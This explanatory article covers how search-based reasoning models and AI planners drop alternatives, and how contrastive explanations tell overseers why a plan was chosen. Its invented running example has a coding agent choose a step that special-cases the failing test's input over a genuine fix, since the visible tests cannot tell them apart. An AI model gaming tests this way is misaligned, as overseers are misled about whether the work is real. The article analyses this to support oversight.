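# Explaining why a search-based reasoning model rejected the alternatives it considered

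## How a search generates alternatives and drops them

In search-based reasoning, an AI system produces several complete or partial solutions to a problem, scores them and keeps one. Chess programs and route planners have worked this way for decades. More recently, developers have applied the idea to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. For example, Google offers subscribers Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that explores several hypotheses in parallel.

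The user of a search-based reasoning model normally sees only the alternative it chose. An overseer, meaning the person or AI system responsible for checking the choice, may also want to know why the model rejected the others. The answer depends on how the search works, because a search can lose a good alternative in several different ways, some of which leave no record.

### Planning tasks and planners

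Many methods for explaining rejected alternatives come from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions towards a goal. A planning task consists of states, actions, a starting state, a goal and usually a cost for each action. A state lists the facts that hold at one moment, for example that the truck and the parcel are both at the depot. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the action is possible) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). Loading the parcel, for instance, requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same place, and afterwards the parcel is in the truck and no longer at the depot. A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that leads from the starting state to the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. The plan's cost is the sum $c(a_1) + \dots + c(a_n)$.

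In the simplest version, classical planning, there is one known starting state, the outcome of every action is certain, and actions happen one at a time. Anyone with the task description can check a plan mechanically by applying the actions' effects in order and examining the resulting state.

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) notes that a planner, the program that finds the plan, typically uses heuristic search. The program grows a tree of states from the starting state. For each node $n$, it records $g(n)$, the cost of reaching the node, and $h(n)$, an estimate of the remaining cost. It then expands the node with the lowest $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$. If $h$ never overestimates, $A^*$, the best-known algorithm of this kind, is guaranteed to return a lowest-cost plan. Every branch it left unexpanded then had an $f$ at least as high as the cost of that plan, which proves that no plan through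 the branch could have had a lower cost. Many planners give up this guarantee for speed, but they keep the task description, which anyone can use to test a rejected plan afterward.

### Generator, evaluator and selection rule

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes language-model search in the terms of planning research. A state is the problem statement followed by the reasoning steps written so far. The language model proposes next steps rather than choosing from a fixed list of actions. It can propose only a handful, because the number of possible next steps grows exponentially with their length. If the system repeats the request, it may get different ones.

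Such a search has three parts. The generator is the language model that writes the branches. A branch is one line of reasoning or action, partial or complete. The evaluator scores the branches, and can be a test suite, a trained reward model, a vote, or the language model itself. The selection rule uses the scores or votes to choose one branch. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model* (2024) uses a similar division into a proposer and a verifier.

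A generator can sample its proposals independently or list several at once. Sharon warns that listed proposals are often less varied, because models tend to fall back on a few likely ones. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), divides evaluators into outcome reward models, which score finished solutions, and process reward models, which score the steps along the way. It also separates evaluators trained for the job from language models that grade their own work.

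These searches differ from classical planning mainly in how they evaluate branches. Sharon compared twelve implementations and found none that calculated its estimates from an explicit model of the task. Where they scored unfinished branches, they used approximations fitted to data, such as a model's rating of its own progress. They made exact checks, such as whether an arithmetic expression equals the target, only on complete branches. Even systems that run $A^*$ over reasoning steps therefore lose its guarantee of finding an optimal solution, and a low score does not prove that a branch would have failed.

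### A running example

Later sections return to the following invented example. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, must fix a failing program. It proposes three first steps. From each step it runs 16 rollouts, meaning it continues the work to a finished repair 16 times, only to estimate how promising the step is. A step's score is the share of its rollouts that pass the visible tests, which are the tests the agent can run itself.

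Step A adds a special case for the exact input used in the failing test and scores 13 of 16. Step B repairs the real fault and scores 12. Step C scores 6, and the agent drops it at once because it prunes any step that scores below half. The agent then takes step A. It never generated another possible step, D.

The scoring method has a real ancestor. Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They had a language model, the "completer", finish the solution $N$ times from a given step, and they turned the $N$ final answers $a_j$ into a score by comparing them with the known correct answer $a^*$:

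$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = 1 \text{ if any } a_j = a^*, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

*Math-Shepherd* used eight completions per step and trained a process reward model on the results. The coding agent instead runs its rollouts when it makes a decision, using the visible tests in place of the answer key. Under soft scoring, A gets 0.81, B 0.75 and C 0.38. Under hard scoring, all three get 1, so the agent would have kept C and needed some other way to choose.

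### The main forms of search

**Tree search** branches at every step. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP, a system in which one language model both proposes actions and predicts the state each action would lead to. The reward for a step can combine several signals: the probability the model assigned to the action, how often repeated answers to the same sub-question agreed, and the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the step was correct. Each search round follows the tree down to a promising leaf, adds new children, runs a rollout to an end point, and passes the reward back up the path. A formula chooses the path down by balancing branches that have scored well against branches with few visits.

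RAP stops searching after a preset number of rounds and then picks a path. Hao and colleagues list three ways to pick it: follow the highest-valued action at each step down from the root, take the single path that earned the most reward, or take the path to the most-visited leaf. They found that taking the path with the most reward often worked best. The three rules can select different paths from the same tree, so the choice of rule, which is independent of how the tree was grown, may be why a branch was rejected.

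**Beam search** is stricter. As *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes it, the system extends several partial branches, ranks all the extensions together and keeps only the top *N*. A reward model usually scores the extensions. One variant, which *LATTS* (2025) calls lookahead search, runs each branch a few steps further before scoring it, so that the score reflects where the step leads. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) instead describes a method that generates one new step per candidate, uses the verifier to prune the candidates immediately, and extends only those that remain. This saves a good deal of computation, but a branch can be dropped on the basis of one step.

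**Parallel attempts** skip the intermediate scoring. The system writes *N* complete solutions independently, then either takes a majority vote over the final answers or keeps the solution with the best score (best-of-N). *Math-Shepherd* also tests a weighted vote, which adds up the reward scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Each rule rejects some different solutions, and the paper compares their accuracy on 256 solutions per problem. With solutions from DeepSeek-67B on competition mathematics, a majority vote got 45.4% of problems right, keeping the solution with the best process reward model score got 47.0%, and the weighted vote got 48.1%. On easier school problems, the weighted vote did slightly worse than best-of-N, 92.5% against 93.3%.

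This form is common for coding agents. In September 2025, the AI developer Anthropic reported a "high compute" result for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Anthropic sampled several attempts, discarded any patch that broke the visible regression tests (which check whether existing behaviour still works), and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The score was 82.0%, compared with 77.2% for single attempts. This is close to the invented example, except that the alternatives are finished patches rather than first steps. Teams of agents can also produce the attempts. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran many small teams side by side and kept the best team's result, which beat the same number of separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks.

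An agent with no outside check has to judge its own attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compares three methods: a yes-or-no verdict on each attempt, a series of pairwise comparisons in which the better attempt moves up, and a majority vote. With all three, the agents sometimes failed to pick out the best attempt they had produced.

**A single long chain of thought** can also contain a search, in which a reasoning model tries an idea, drops it and tries another. The same process generates and drops the ideas, without a separate evaluator or an explicit selection rule. Phrases such as "wait" or "another approach" often mark the switches. *Retro-Search* (2025) uses these phrases to find where a model switched, then runs rollouts along the paths the model did not take.

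### How an alternative loses, and what record remains

These forms of search give an alternative six ways to lose.

| How it lost | What happened | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Never generated | The generator did not propose it | None |
| Pruned early | A partial branch missed a cut-off or a place in the top few | The partial branch and its score, if the system logs them; nothing about how it would have ended |
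| Outscored | Another branch got a higher score | Both branches and both scores |
| Outvoted | More attempts reached a different answer | Every attempt and the tally; no judgement of any single attempt |
| Abandoned mid-text | The model changed ideas within one chain | The text around the switch, with or without a stated reason |
| Left unexplored | The budget ran out | A waiting branch or an unfinished attempt, if the system saves it |

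In the running example, the search never generated D, pruned C early, and scored A above B. An overseer who reads the agent's entire log will not find D. They can discover it only by thinking of it independently or by running the generator again, which might not produce it.

Two kinds of pruning should be recorded separately in a log. Some systems check whether partial branches are valid. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, such a check removes any line that divides by zero, and nothing useful is lost. Most pruning works by rank or threshold, and Sharon points out that on open-ended tasks it removes lower-ranked branches whether or not they were invalid. Beam search also can't return to a branch it has pruned, so it can permanently lose a branch on the best path to a solution early in the search.

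Alternatives that lose on score or votes leave the fullest record, but it can be less informative than it looks. The coding agent in *SWE-Master* (2026) scores its candidate patches with a simulated test report and picks at random when several share the top score, so there is no reason why the others in the tie lost. With voting, if a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, more votes make the right answer more likely to lose. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tracked accuracy on individual problems as the number of attempts rose and found that on some problems it fell towards zero.

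A rejection is hardest to interpret when the model abandons an alternative partway through its text. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reconstructs a tree from a single chain of thought. A language model labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis or closing a branch. An ordinary program then replays the operations to build the tree and checks at each node whether a correct solution was still reachable. This can distinguish premature switches from justified ones when the wording does not. In one logic puzzle, the model used wording that signalled a switch both at step 86, where it dropped a case that could still have succeeded, and at step 113, where it dropped one it had properly ruled out. Across the paper's data, half of the steps flagged as premature on the basis of switch phrases had in fact left a dead branch.

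Li and colleagues also distinguish abandoning a viable branch from rejecting it for a false reason. The model returned to abandoned branches in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task, and to falsely rejected ones far less often. The typical detour took up about 21% of the whole text after an abandonment and 37.5% after a false rejection. Neither made a wrong final answer much more likely, since the model usually found another route. These results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, on three kinds of puzzle where a program can check whether a branch is still viable. The abandonment labels are the least reliable part of the work, since human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that the tool flagged as underthinking, its category for giving up too early on viable work.

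Still, the tool had to compute whether an idea was viable because the text rarely makes that clear. An earlier study, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), judged that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct idea the model had started on, and a reader would have had trouble telling which idea was correct. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) caution that a written trace may show parts of the process without being a faithful record of it.

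One remedy is to make the model label its branches as it searches. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained a model to write out a tree with special markers showing whether each branch is viable, a dead end or a goal. It solved every Game of 24 problem in their test, against 17% for a model trained only on single correct chains. The tree gives an overseer a list of the branches the model rejected. But the model predicts the markers just as it predicts the rest of the text, so a "dead end" label shows that the model gave up on a branch, but not whether it was right to.

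Attempts that fail because they run out of budget can still contain a lot of good work. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) gave software agents 50 steps per attempt and saved each patch as it stood when the steps ran out. Grading those saved patches gave a success rate of 42.1%. The standard scoring, which counts a patch only if the agent declares itself finished, gave 0.1%.

### Two questions in "why was B rejected?"

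Someone who asks why the agent rejected B may want to know what is wrong with B or what made the procedure drop it. Planning researchers have long distinguished these two questions. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) contrasts explanations of the algorithm's steps, which help people debug it, with explanations based only on the task description, which are more useful to end users. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), most work in the field focuses on the second kind.

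*Explainable Planning* (2017) argues that a plain-English retelling of the algorithm is generally not what people need, and that "because it got me closer to the goal" does not answer someone who asks a planner why it did something. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) adds that a list of heuristic values does not help much either, and proposes letting the user try an alternative and compare the resulting plan with the planner's own. With a classical planner, comparing plans instead of describing the search leaves out little. If $A^*$ dropped B because every plan through B costs at least as much as the winner, that fact explains both why B is no better and why the search dropped it.

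In the running example, the procedure dropped step B because it scored 12 and step A scored 13, even though nothing is wrong with B and it repairs the real fault. Step A reached 13 because the visible tests cannot distinguish a repair from a special case written for the test input.

B's own score is also an unreliable measure of B. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a rollout score measures the completer's chance of succeeding from a step, not whether the step is correct. A strong completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step, and a weak one can fail from a right step, as *Athena* (2025) observes. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a continuation may repair the flawed step it started from, so that the step gets credit for the repair. B's four failed rollouts may all have gone wrong in later work unrelated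 to the original fix.

The gap that decided between A and B is about what chance alone would produce. If both had the same chance of passing, about 78% per rollout, two batches of 16 would still differ by at least one pass roughly 83% of the time. A second run could easily have picked B.

A candidate can also have a serious defect that played no part in why the search dropped it. Suppose C deletes a function that other programs rely on. A sensible reviewer would reject C for that, but the agent never checked for it and pruned C because ten rollouts failed the visible tests. "C was rejected because it deletes a needed function" would then be a false account of the search, even though it is a good criticism of C. There is no decision to explain for D, because the generator never proposed it, although one can still ask whether D would have been any good.

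The answer an overseer needs depends on the decision they face. To decide whether to accept the agent's patch, they need a comparison of A and B on the merits, which would show that B is better. To decide whether the agent needs better tests or more rollouts, they need to know how it scored the steps. A report that gives only the scores, 13 for A and 12 for B, is accurate, but an overseer could read it and approve the special case without questioning it.

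## Contrastive questions: why this plan and not that one

Someone who asks "why did the agent take step A?" may be wondering why it didn't take B, or why it edited the code at all instead of reporting that the test was wrong. These questions need different answers. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the event to be explained the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". A contrastive explanation cites what separates the fact from the foil.

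### Facts and foils

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. This explanation works for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too. Lipton's "difference condition" requires the answer to name a cause of the fact (what happened) that has no counterpart in the history of the foil (what the questioner expected instead).

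Contrastive questions are easier to answer than they look. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) report Lipton's point that an explainer who knows the difference between two cases can give a complete answer without knowing every cause of either. They also report that most researchers in the field think all why-questions have a foil, stated or not. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They argue that some people who ask "why?" are curious about how a fact fits into the world and need an unbroken causal story, while contrastive questions typically follow a surprise. This dispute matters less for rejected alternatives than for explanation in general, because "why was B rejected?" already names its foil.

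When a question doesn't state the foil, the listener has to guess it. The experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) support the view that people guess by working out which alternative the questioner would have thought of after learning the outcome. Results for language models diverged, and the study suggests that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, distinguishes contrastive questions, which ask about something the agent did, with an alternative for reference, from counterfactual questions, which ask about something it did not do. "Why did you take A instead of B?" is contrastive, and "What would have happened if you had taken B?" is counterfactual. Most of the planning methods answer the contrastive question by answering the counterfactual one. They build a plan that contains B and let the user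 compare it with the original. Usage of these terms varies. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, applies "counterfactual" to any "why P rather than Q?" question with a hypothetical Q, and "bi-factual" to questions about two things that both happened, such as why the agent wrote a special case today when it repaired a similar fault properly yesterday.

### What people ask about plans

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first checked which questions people ask about plans. They showed 15 people with no planning background three animated plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question that occurred to them. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" and 5 were "how". Krarup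 and colleagues sorted the questions into seven contrastive types and a group for the rest.

| Question | Number asked |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan include action A, rather than leave it out? | 75 |
| Why does it take A at this point, rather than action B? | 35 |
| Why does it leave A out, rather than include it? | 17 |
| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
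| Why does A happen outside a given time window, rather than only inside it? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than a stated amount earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does A not happen within a given time window? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

The seven types cover 151 questions, or 90%, but that figure depends on how the researchers interpreted the questions. When a participant asked about an action without naming an alternative, the researchers took the foil to be the same plan without that action. Only the 35 questions in the second row named a different action that the participant expected instead. The study is good evidence that people ask "why" about particular actions, but weaker evidence that they nearly always have a definite foil in mind.

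People ask different questions in other settings. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of people assessing an agent that played the video game StarCraft, in which over 70% of questions were "what" questions, mostly about information the players could not see. In *RADAR-X*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) gave 35 students a delivery problem, let them choose a plan and then showed them a different one. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their own plan. The other 20 chose the broader option, which asked why it had suggested this plan rather than any other. The students had no stake in the outcome, and Valmeekam and colleagues expect experts with strong preferences to ask about their own alternative more often.

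### Turning a question into a constraint

Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by solving the planning task again with the foil built in. *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning*, an earlier paper by Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that starts at waypoint 0 and must visit waypoints 1 to 5 along one-way and two-way paths. The planner's route is 0, 2, 1, 2, 5, 3, 5, 0, 4, which takes 19.80 time units. A user notices that the robot goes from 2 to 1 and straight back to 2, which looks wasteful.

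1. The user asks why the plan includes the move from 1 to 2, rather than leaving it out. The foil becomes a constraint: the plan must not contain that move.
2. The system writes the constraint into the task description, which produces a restricted task.
3. The same planner solves the restricted task. Its new route is 0, 2, 5, 3, 5, 2, 1, 0, 4.
4. A separate checking program confirms that the new plan is valid for the original task.
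5. The user sees both plans side by side, with their costs. The new one takes 20.81, so avoiding the apparent waste costs an extra 1.01.
6. The user stops there, or asks another question about either plan.

In the formal version, $\Pi$ is the planning task and $\phi$ is a constraint property, meaning a condition that any given plan either satisfies or does not. The restricted task $\Pi \times \phi$ must meet one requirement:

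$$\text{if } \pi \text{ is a plan for } \Pi \times \phi, \text{ then } \pi \text{ is a plan for } \Pi \text{ and } \pi \text{ satisfies } \phi.$$

Further questions add further constraints, as in $(\Pi \times \phi_1) \times \phi_2$. For any valid plan, some sequence of constraints leaves it as the only solution, so a user who keeps adding constraints can in principle reach any plan. The user and the planner need a shared vocabulary, however. If the task description cannot refer to the time between two actions, the user cannot directly ask why a pallet took so long to arrive, but can approximate the question by tightening other constraints step by step.

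To force an action into the plan, the system adds a new fact to the goal that only this action can make true. To keep an action out of a certain period, it uses a fact that is true at the start and must be true at the end, and makes the action delete that fact if it occurs during that period. The planner needs no modification because a task with these constraints is still an ordinary planning task.

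Every solution to the restricted task must satisfy the foil, but the restricted task may exclude some plans that also satisfy it. This matters when the planner finds no solution. Suppose the user asks why the robot goes from 2 to 5 rather than from 2 to 4. For this type of question, the system keeps all the earlier moves, replaces the move to 5 with a move to 4, and plans onward. There is no solution because waypoint 4 is a dead end and the robot has not yet visited 3 or 5. But the robot can move from 2 to 4 if it makes that move last. The route 0, 2, 1, 2, 5, 3, 5, 2, 4 is valid and takes 20.81. The user therefore has to know whether the system tested moving to 4 at this point in the plan or moving from 2 to 4 at any point.

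A planner can also satisfy a foil in a pointless way. In a warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, store two pallets in 20.0 time units. A user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4. The planner returns a plan that takes 23.0 units, in which Tom prepares shelf 4 but never uses it, and otherwise does much the same as before. Krarup and colleagues therefore devised a stricter constraint requiring the action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, which takes about 29 units, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. Preparing the shelf is now part of the chain of actions that leads to the goal, but the user has learned little about whether preparing it was sensible.

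Krarup and colleagues tried the system on 20 volunteers, who explored the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or saw no use in asking more questions. Half of them saw the two plans with costs and differences highlighted, and half saw the plans side by side without highlighting. On a five-point scale, median satisfaction was 4 with highlighting and 3 without. Both groups received the alternative plans, so the study measures the value of the highlighting, not of contrastive explanation itself. It also measures satisfaction rather than understanding. The volunteers' comments are more informative than the scores. One wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". A user who sees two plans side by side can tell that they differ and by how much, but still has to work out the reason.

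### One truck or two

In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni work through a delivery problem that shows why it matters how the system builds the alternative plan. Two packages, two drivers and two trucks start at location A, and the packages must go to B and C. The planner uses both trucks. Each driver boards a truck (10 time units), loads one package (10), drives to a destination (30) and unloads (10). Both deliveries finish at time 62, which includes a gap of 2 before unloading.

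The user wants to keep one truck in reserve and asks why the plan loads package 1 into truck 2 rather than into truck 1, where package 2 already is. If the system requires package 1 to go into truck 1 and plans again from the start, the planner moves package 2 to truck 2, and the deliveries again finish at 62. The new plan contains the action the user asked for but still uses both trucks.

If the system instead keeps the plan up to that moment, applies the user's action and plans onward, both packages are in truck 1. The truck reaches B and unloads by 62, drives on to C for another 30 and finishes unloading at 104. The difference is

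$$104 - 62 = 42,$$

or 68% longer. It consists of the extra drive (30), an unloading that can no longer happen in parallel (10) and one more gap (2). This answers the question the user had in mind. Using one truck is possible and costs 42 time units, and a user who badly wants a truck in reserve may decide to pay that.

Keeping the early part of the plan also has a drawback, because the planner chose those actions for a different purpose. In a variant of the problem, one driver starts a 60-unit walk away from the trucks. The delivery still waits for this driver, although the other driver is already there and could drive the truck, and it finishes at 186. When the system also replans the actions before the user's, the other driver does the whole job by 104. A user who saw only the first version would greatly overestimate how much longer delivery takes with one truck. This problem arises because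 the user's foil was a feature of the whole plan, "uses only one truck", but the interface accepted only a single replacement action.

### Partial and impossible foils

Few people have a complete alternative plan in mind. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, point out that the foil for "why isn't action *a* in the plan?" is every plan that contains *a*. The system must then choose which of those plans to show, and a fair comparison should use the best one.

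RADAR-X, the decision-support system that Valmeekam and colleagues built, accepts a foil made up of several actions and an order for them. In their example, a fire chief planning the response to a small fire in Tempe, Arizona, wants to send small engines, send big engines, post on social media and address the press, in that order. No plan can contain all four, because in the system's model of the task, sending the small engines rules out sending the big ones, and posting on social media rules out a separate press address.

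RADAR-X can explain why the foil fails by correcting the chief's understanding of the task, an approach called model reconciliation. It looks for the smallest correction that leaves no way to complete the foil. Here one correction is enough, so RADAR-X reports only the clash between social media and the press address. The smallest correction proves that the foil fails but doesn't list everything wrong with it. The chief might drop the social media post, try again and then run into the clash between the engines.

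The system can also salvage part of the foil. It lets the planner take each requested action at its normal cost or discard it at a very high cost, so minimising cost means keeping as many of the actions as possible. In the example, the planner keeps the small engines and the press address. Those may be the two the chief cares about least, so RADAR-X can instead list the conflicting actions and let the chief choose, or offer the largest combinations that work. Both options require searching subsets of the foil, which took about 30 seconds for these four actions, and the time grows very quickly as foils get longer.

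### Ties, missed plans and unfinished searches

The comparison is most convincing when the foil leads to a clearly worse plan and the planner is known to find the best plan.

A foil may be as good as the chosen plan. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by requiring an explanation to let the listener verify that the planner's method would not produce the foil, or that the foil is equivalent to the chosen plan or worse. In the delivery problem, the plan with the swapped packages ties with the chosen plan at 62. "Your version is just as good" is then a true and complete answer on the merits, but it doesn't explain the choice, because the planner's criteria favor neither plan. Something else in the program decided between them. Krarup and colleagues mention that the way an internal list is sorted can change the order in which a planner explores options, and comparing the finished plans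 cannot reveal such a cause.

The planner may also never have examined the foil. The method works just as well then, because it builds the alternative from scratch, which is an advantage over reading a log. It could assess a step like D in the running example, which the search never generated. But the user sees the same side-by-side display whether the planner examined the foil at length, dropped it quickly or never considered it. Krarup and colleagues say that their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process, because the constraints are independent of the planner.

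Then there are planners that do not guarantee the best plan, which includes most planners for tasks with time and numeric quantities. Let $c(\pi)$ be the cost of the original plan, $c(\pi_\phi)$ the cost of the plan found with the foil imposed, and $c^*_\phi$ the cost of the best plan that satisfies the foil. All that is certain is

$$c^*_\phi \le c(\pi_\phi).$$

If $c(\pi_\phi) < c(\pi)$, the foil allows a better plan, which proves the user right however weak the planner is. If $c(\pi_\phi) \ge c(\pi)$, the foil may be worse, or the planner may have missed the best way to carry it out, so this result can't prove the user wrong when the planner is weak.

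Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 problems from planning competitions. Each question added a constraint to the task, and the planner had three minutes to solve each constrained task, or six for one slow problem. On the harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans than the original. In one case, replacing a single action cut the plan's duration from 256 to 171. The questions did not target any visible weakness, yet the correct reply to "why not my alternative?" would often have been that the planner had not found it. Finding a better plan this way shows that the search missed something, but not whether it pruned that plan, misjudged it or ran out of time before reaching it.

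The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 restricted tasks within the time limit. None of the 86 was proved unsolvable, so a user who gets no answer can't tell whether the alternative they asked about is impossible or just difficult. Failures were most common when the question was why the plan includes an action rather than leaving it out, which is also the question people ask most. Of 120 such questions, 30 went unanswered. The method was otherwise fast, with a median extra planning time of under four seconds on every problem. After 12 constraints in a row, more than twice as many as the volunteers typically asked for, 20 of 30 problems were still solvable.

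*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* addresses both weaknesses for systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a car that accelerates. After finding a plan that satisfies the foil, its tool repeatedly re-models the task and plans again, looking for an alternative that can compete with the original on duration or length. This makes the comparison fairer to the user's suggestion. When the planner returns no plan, a separate analysis tries to prove that none exists within a fixed bound. Such a proof does not rule out longer plans, and no method can settle the question for all such systems, because the general problem is undecidable.

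### Reading the contrast off the decision itself

All of these methods construct the foil and evaluate the result. Winikoff's 2026 extension instead examines the choice the agent made. It applies to belief-desire-intention agents, programs that pursue goals by choosing among options a programmer has written into a tree. At each choice, the agent checks which options its current beliefs allow and takes the one it prefers.

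In Winikoff's example, an agent needs a staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that Ann was out, so the agent couldn't use the coffee machine in her office, and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it got its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the agent leaves out everything the two options have in common and says only that it had its own card and prefers using it. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the full explanations grew longer while the contrastive answers stayed about the same length.

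Because the program chooses by checking these conditions and preferences, the answer describes what produced the decision as well as how the options compare. Model restriction does not offer this. However, the method handles only a narrow range of foils. A foil is valid only if it and the chosen action begin different branches of the same choice in the tree, so the agent cannot answer questions about an option that its programmer never wrote down. Language models do not have such a tree, and for them the nearest equivalent of model restriction is to run the model again with the foil forced.

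Winikoff also tested the answers on people, analysing 104 responses about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants trusted contrastive answers somewhat more than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone on a five-point scale. They preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suspects that the software chose the wrong foil in one scenario. Its answer explained why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Participants who had never thought of tossing it may have been wondering why the robot flipped it at all.

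## Summaries of the space of possible plans

A single alternative plan can mislead the user. Suppose a user asks for a plan that uses only one truck, and the planner's new plan also delivers the parcels in a different order. The user can't tell whether using one truck requires that order or the planner just happened to choose it. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) therefore looks for what all the alternatives have in common. When a user asks why a plan doesn't achieve some goal, its system lists the other goals the user would have to give up in any plan that achieved it.

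### Plan properties and entailment

The method suits oversubscription planning, where a task has more goals than one plan can achieve. Each task has hard goals, soft goals that are desirable but optional, and a cost bound $b$. A plan is an action sequence that achieves all the hard goals and costs at most $b$. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all plans.

A plan property is a yes-or-no feature of a plan, such as "delivers parcel 1" or "uses only one truck". A property $p$ entails a property $q$ if every plan in $\Pi$ that has $p$ also has $q$:

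$$\{\pi \in \Pi : p(\pi) \text{ is true}\} \subseteq \{\pi \in \Pi : q(\pi) \text{ is true}\}.$$

This kind of entailment depends on the task as well as on logic. In one of Eifler and colleagues' examples, a truck with 13 units of fuel must deliver three parcels, and a second truck has no fuel. Every plan that delivers the first parcel fails to deliver at least one of the other two. If the first truck starts with 16 units, $\Pi$ contains more plans and the entailment no longer holds.

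The most important entailments here are exclusions, in which any plan that achieves all the goals in a set $A$ must give up at least one goal in a set $B$. The three parcels produce eight exclusions, one for each way of dividing them between $A$ and $B$. All eight follow because the truck can deliver any two parcels but not all three. The system therefore only has to find the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together.

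### Conflicts and corrections

A conflict, or minimal unsolvable subset, is a set of goals that no single plan can satisfy together, although some plan satisfies whatever is left when any one of them is removed. A correction, or minimal correction set, is a smallest set of goals to give up so that one plan can satisfy all the rest. If $G$ is the full list of goals, then:

- $K \subseteq G$ is a conflict if no plan satisfies all of $K$, but for every proper subset of $K$ some plan does.
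- $R \subseteq G$ is a correction if some plan satisfies all of $G \setminus R$, but giving up only a proper subset of $R$ is not enough.

The collection of conflicts and the collection of corrections determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. The corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and vice versa. Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, trace this result to work by Reiter in 1987 and by Liffiton and Sakallah in 2008.

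To break every conflict, a correction must remove at least one goal from each. The remaining goals then contain no conflict, so they can be achieved together. This follows because any unachievable set of goals contains a smallest unachievable set, which is a conflict.

A block-stacking task from Eifler and colleagues' experiments has four goals and three conflicts: $\{1,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$. Giving up goal 1 resolves the first two conflicts but not the third, so goal 2, 3 or 4 must also be given up, which gives the corrections $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,4\}$. A user who insists on goal 1 must give up goals 3 and 4.

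### The family afternoon

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses a small household example. A parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both take place in the evening, so the only conflict is $\{\text{cook}, \text{match}\}$, and the two corrections are $\{\text{cook}\}$ and $\{\text{match}\}$. Shopping appears in none of these sets because it is compatible with the other two goals.

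Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match. Let $T = \{\text{shop}, \text{match}\}$ be the goals it satisfies, $F = \{\text{cook}\}$ the goals it doesn't, and $Q = \{\text{cook}\}$ the goals the parent asks about. For "why not cooking?", Fouilhé and colleagues' formula is

$$\min\nolimits_{\subseteq} \{K \setminus Q : K \text{ is a conflict and } K \subseteq T \cup Q\}.$$

The formula keeps the conflicts that adding $Q$ to the current plan would trigger and removes the goals in $Q$ from each. If one resulting set contains another, the formula keeps only the smaller.

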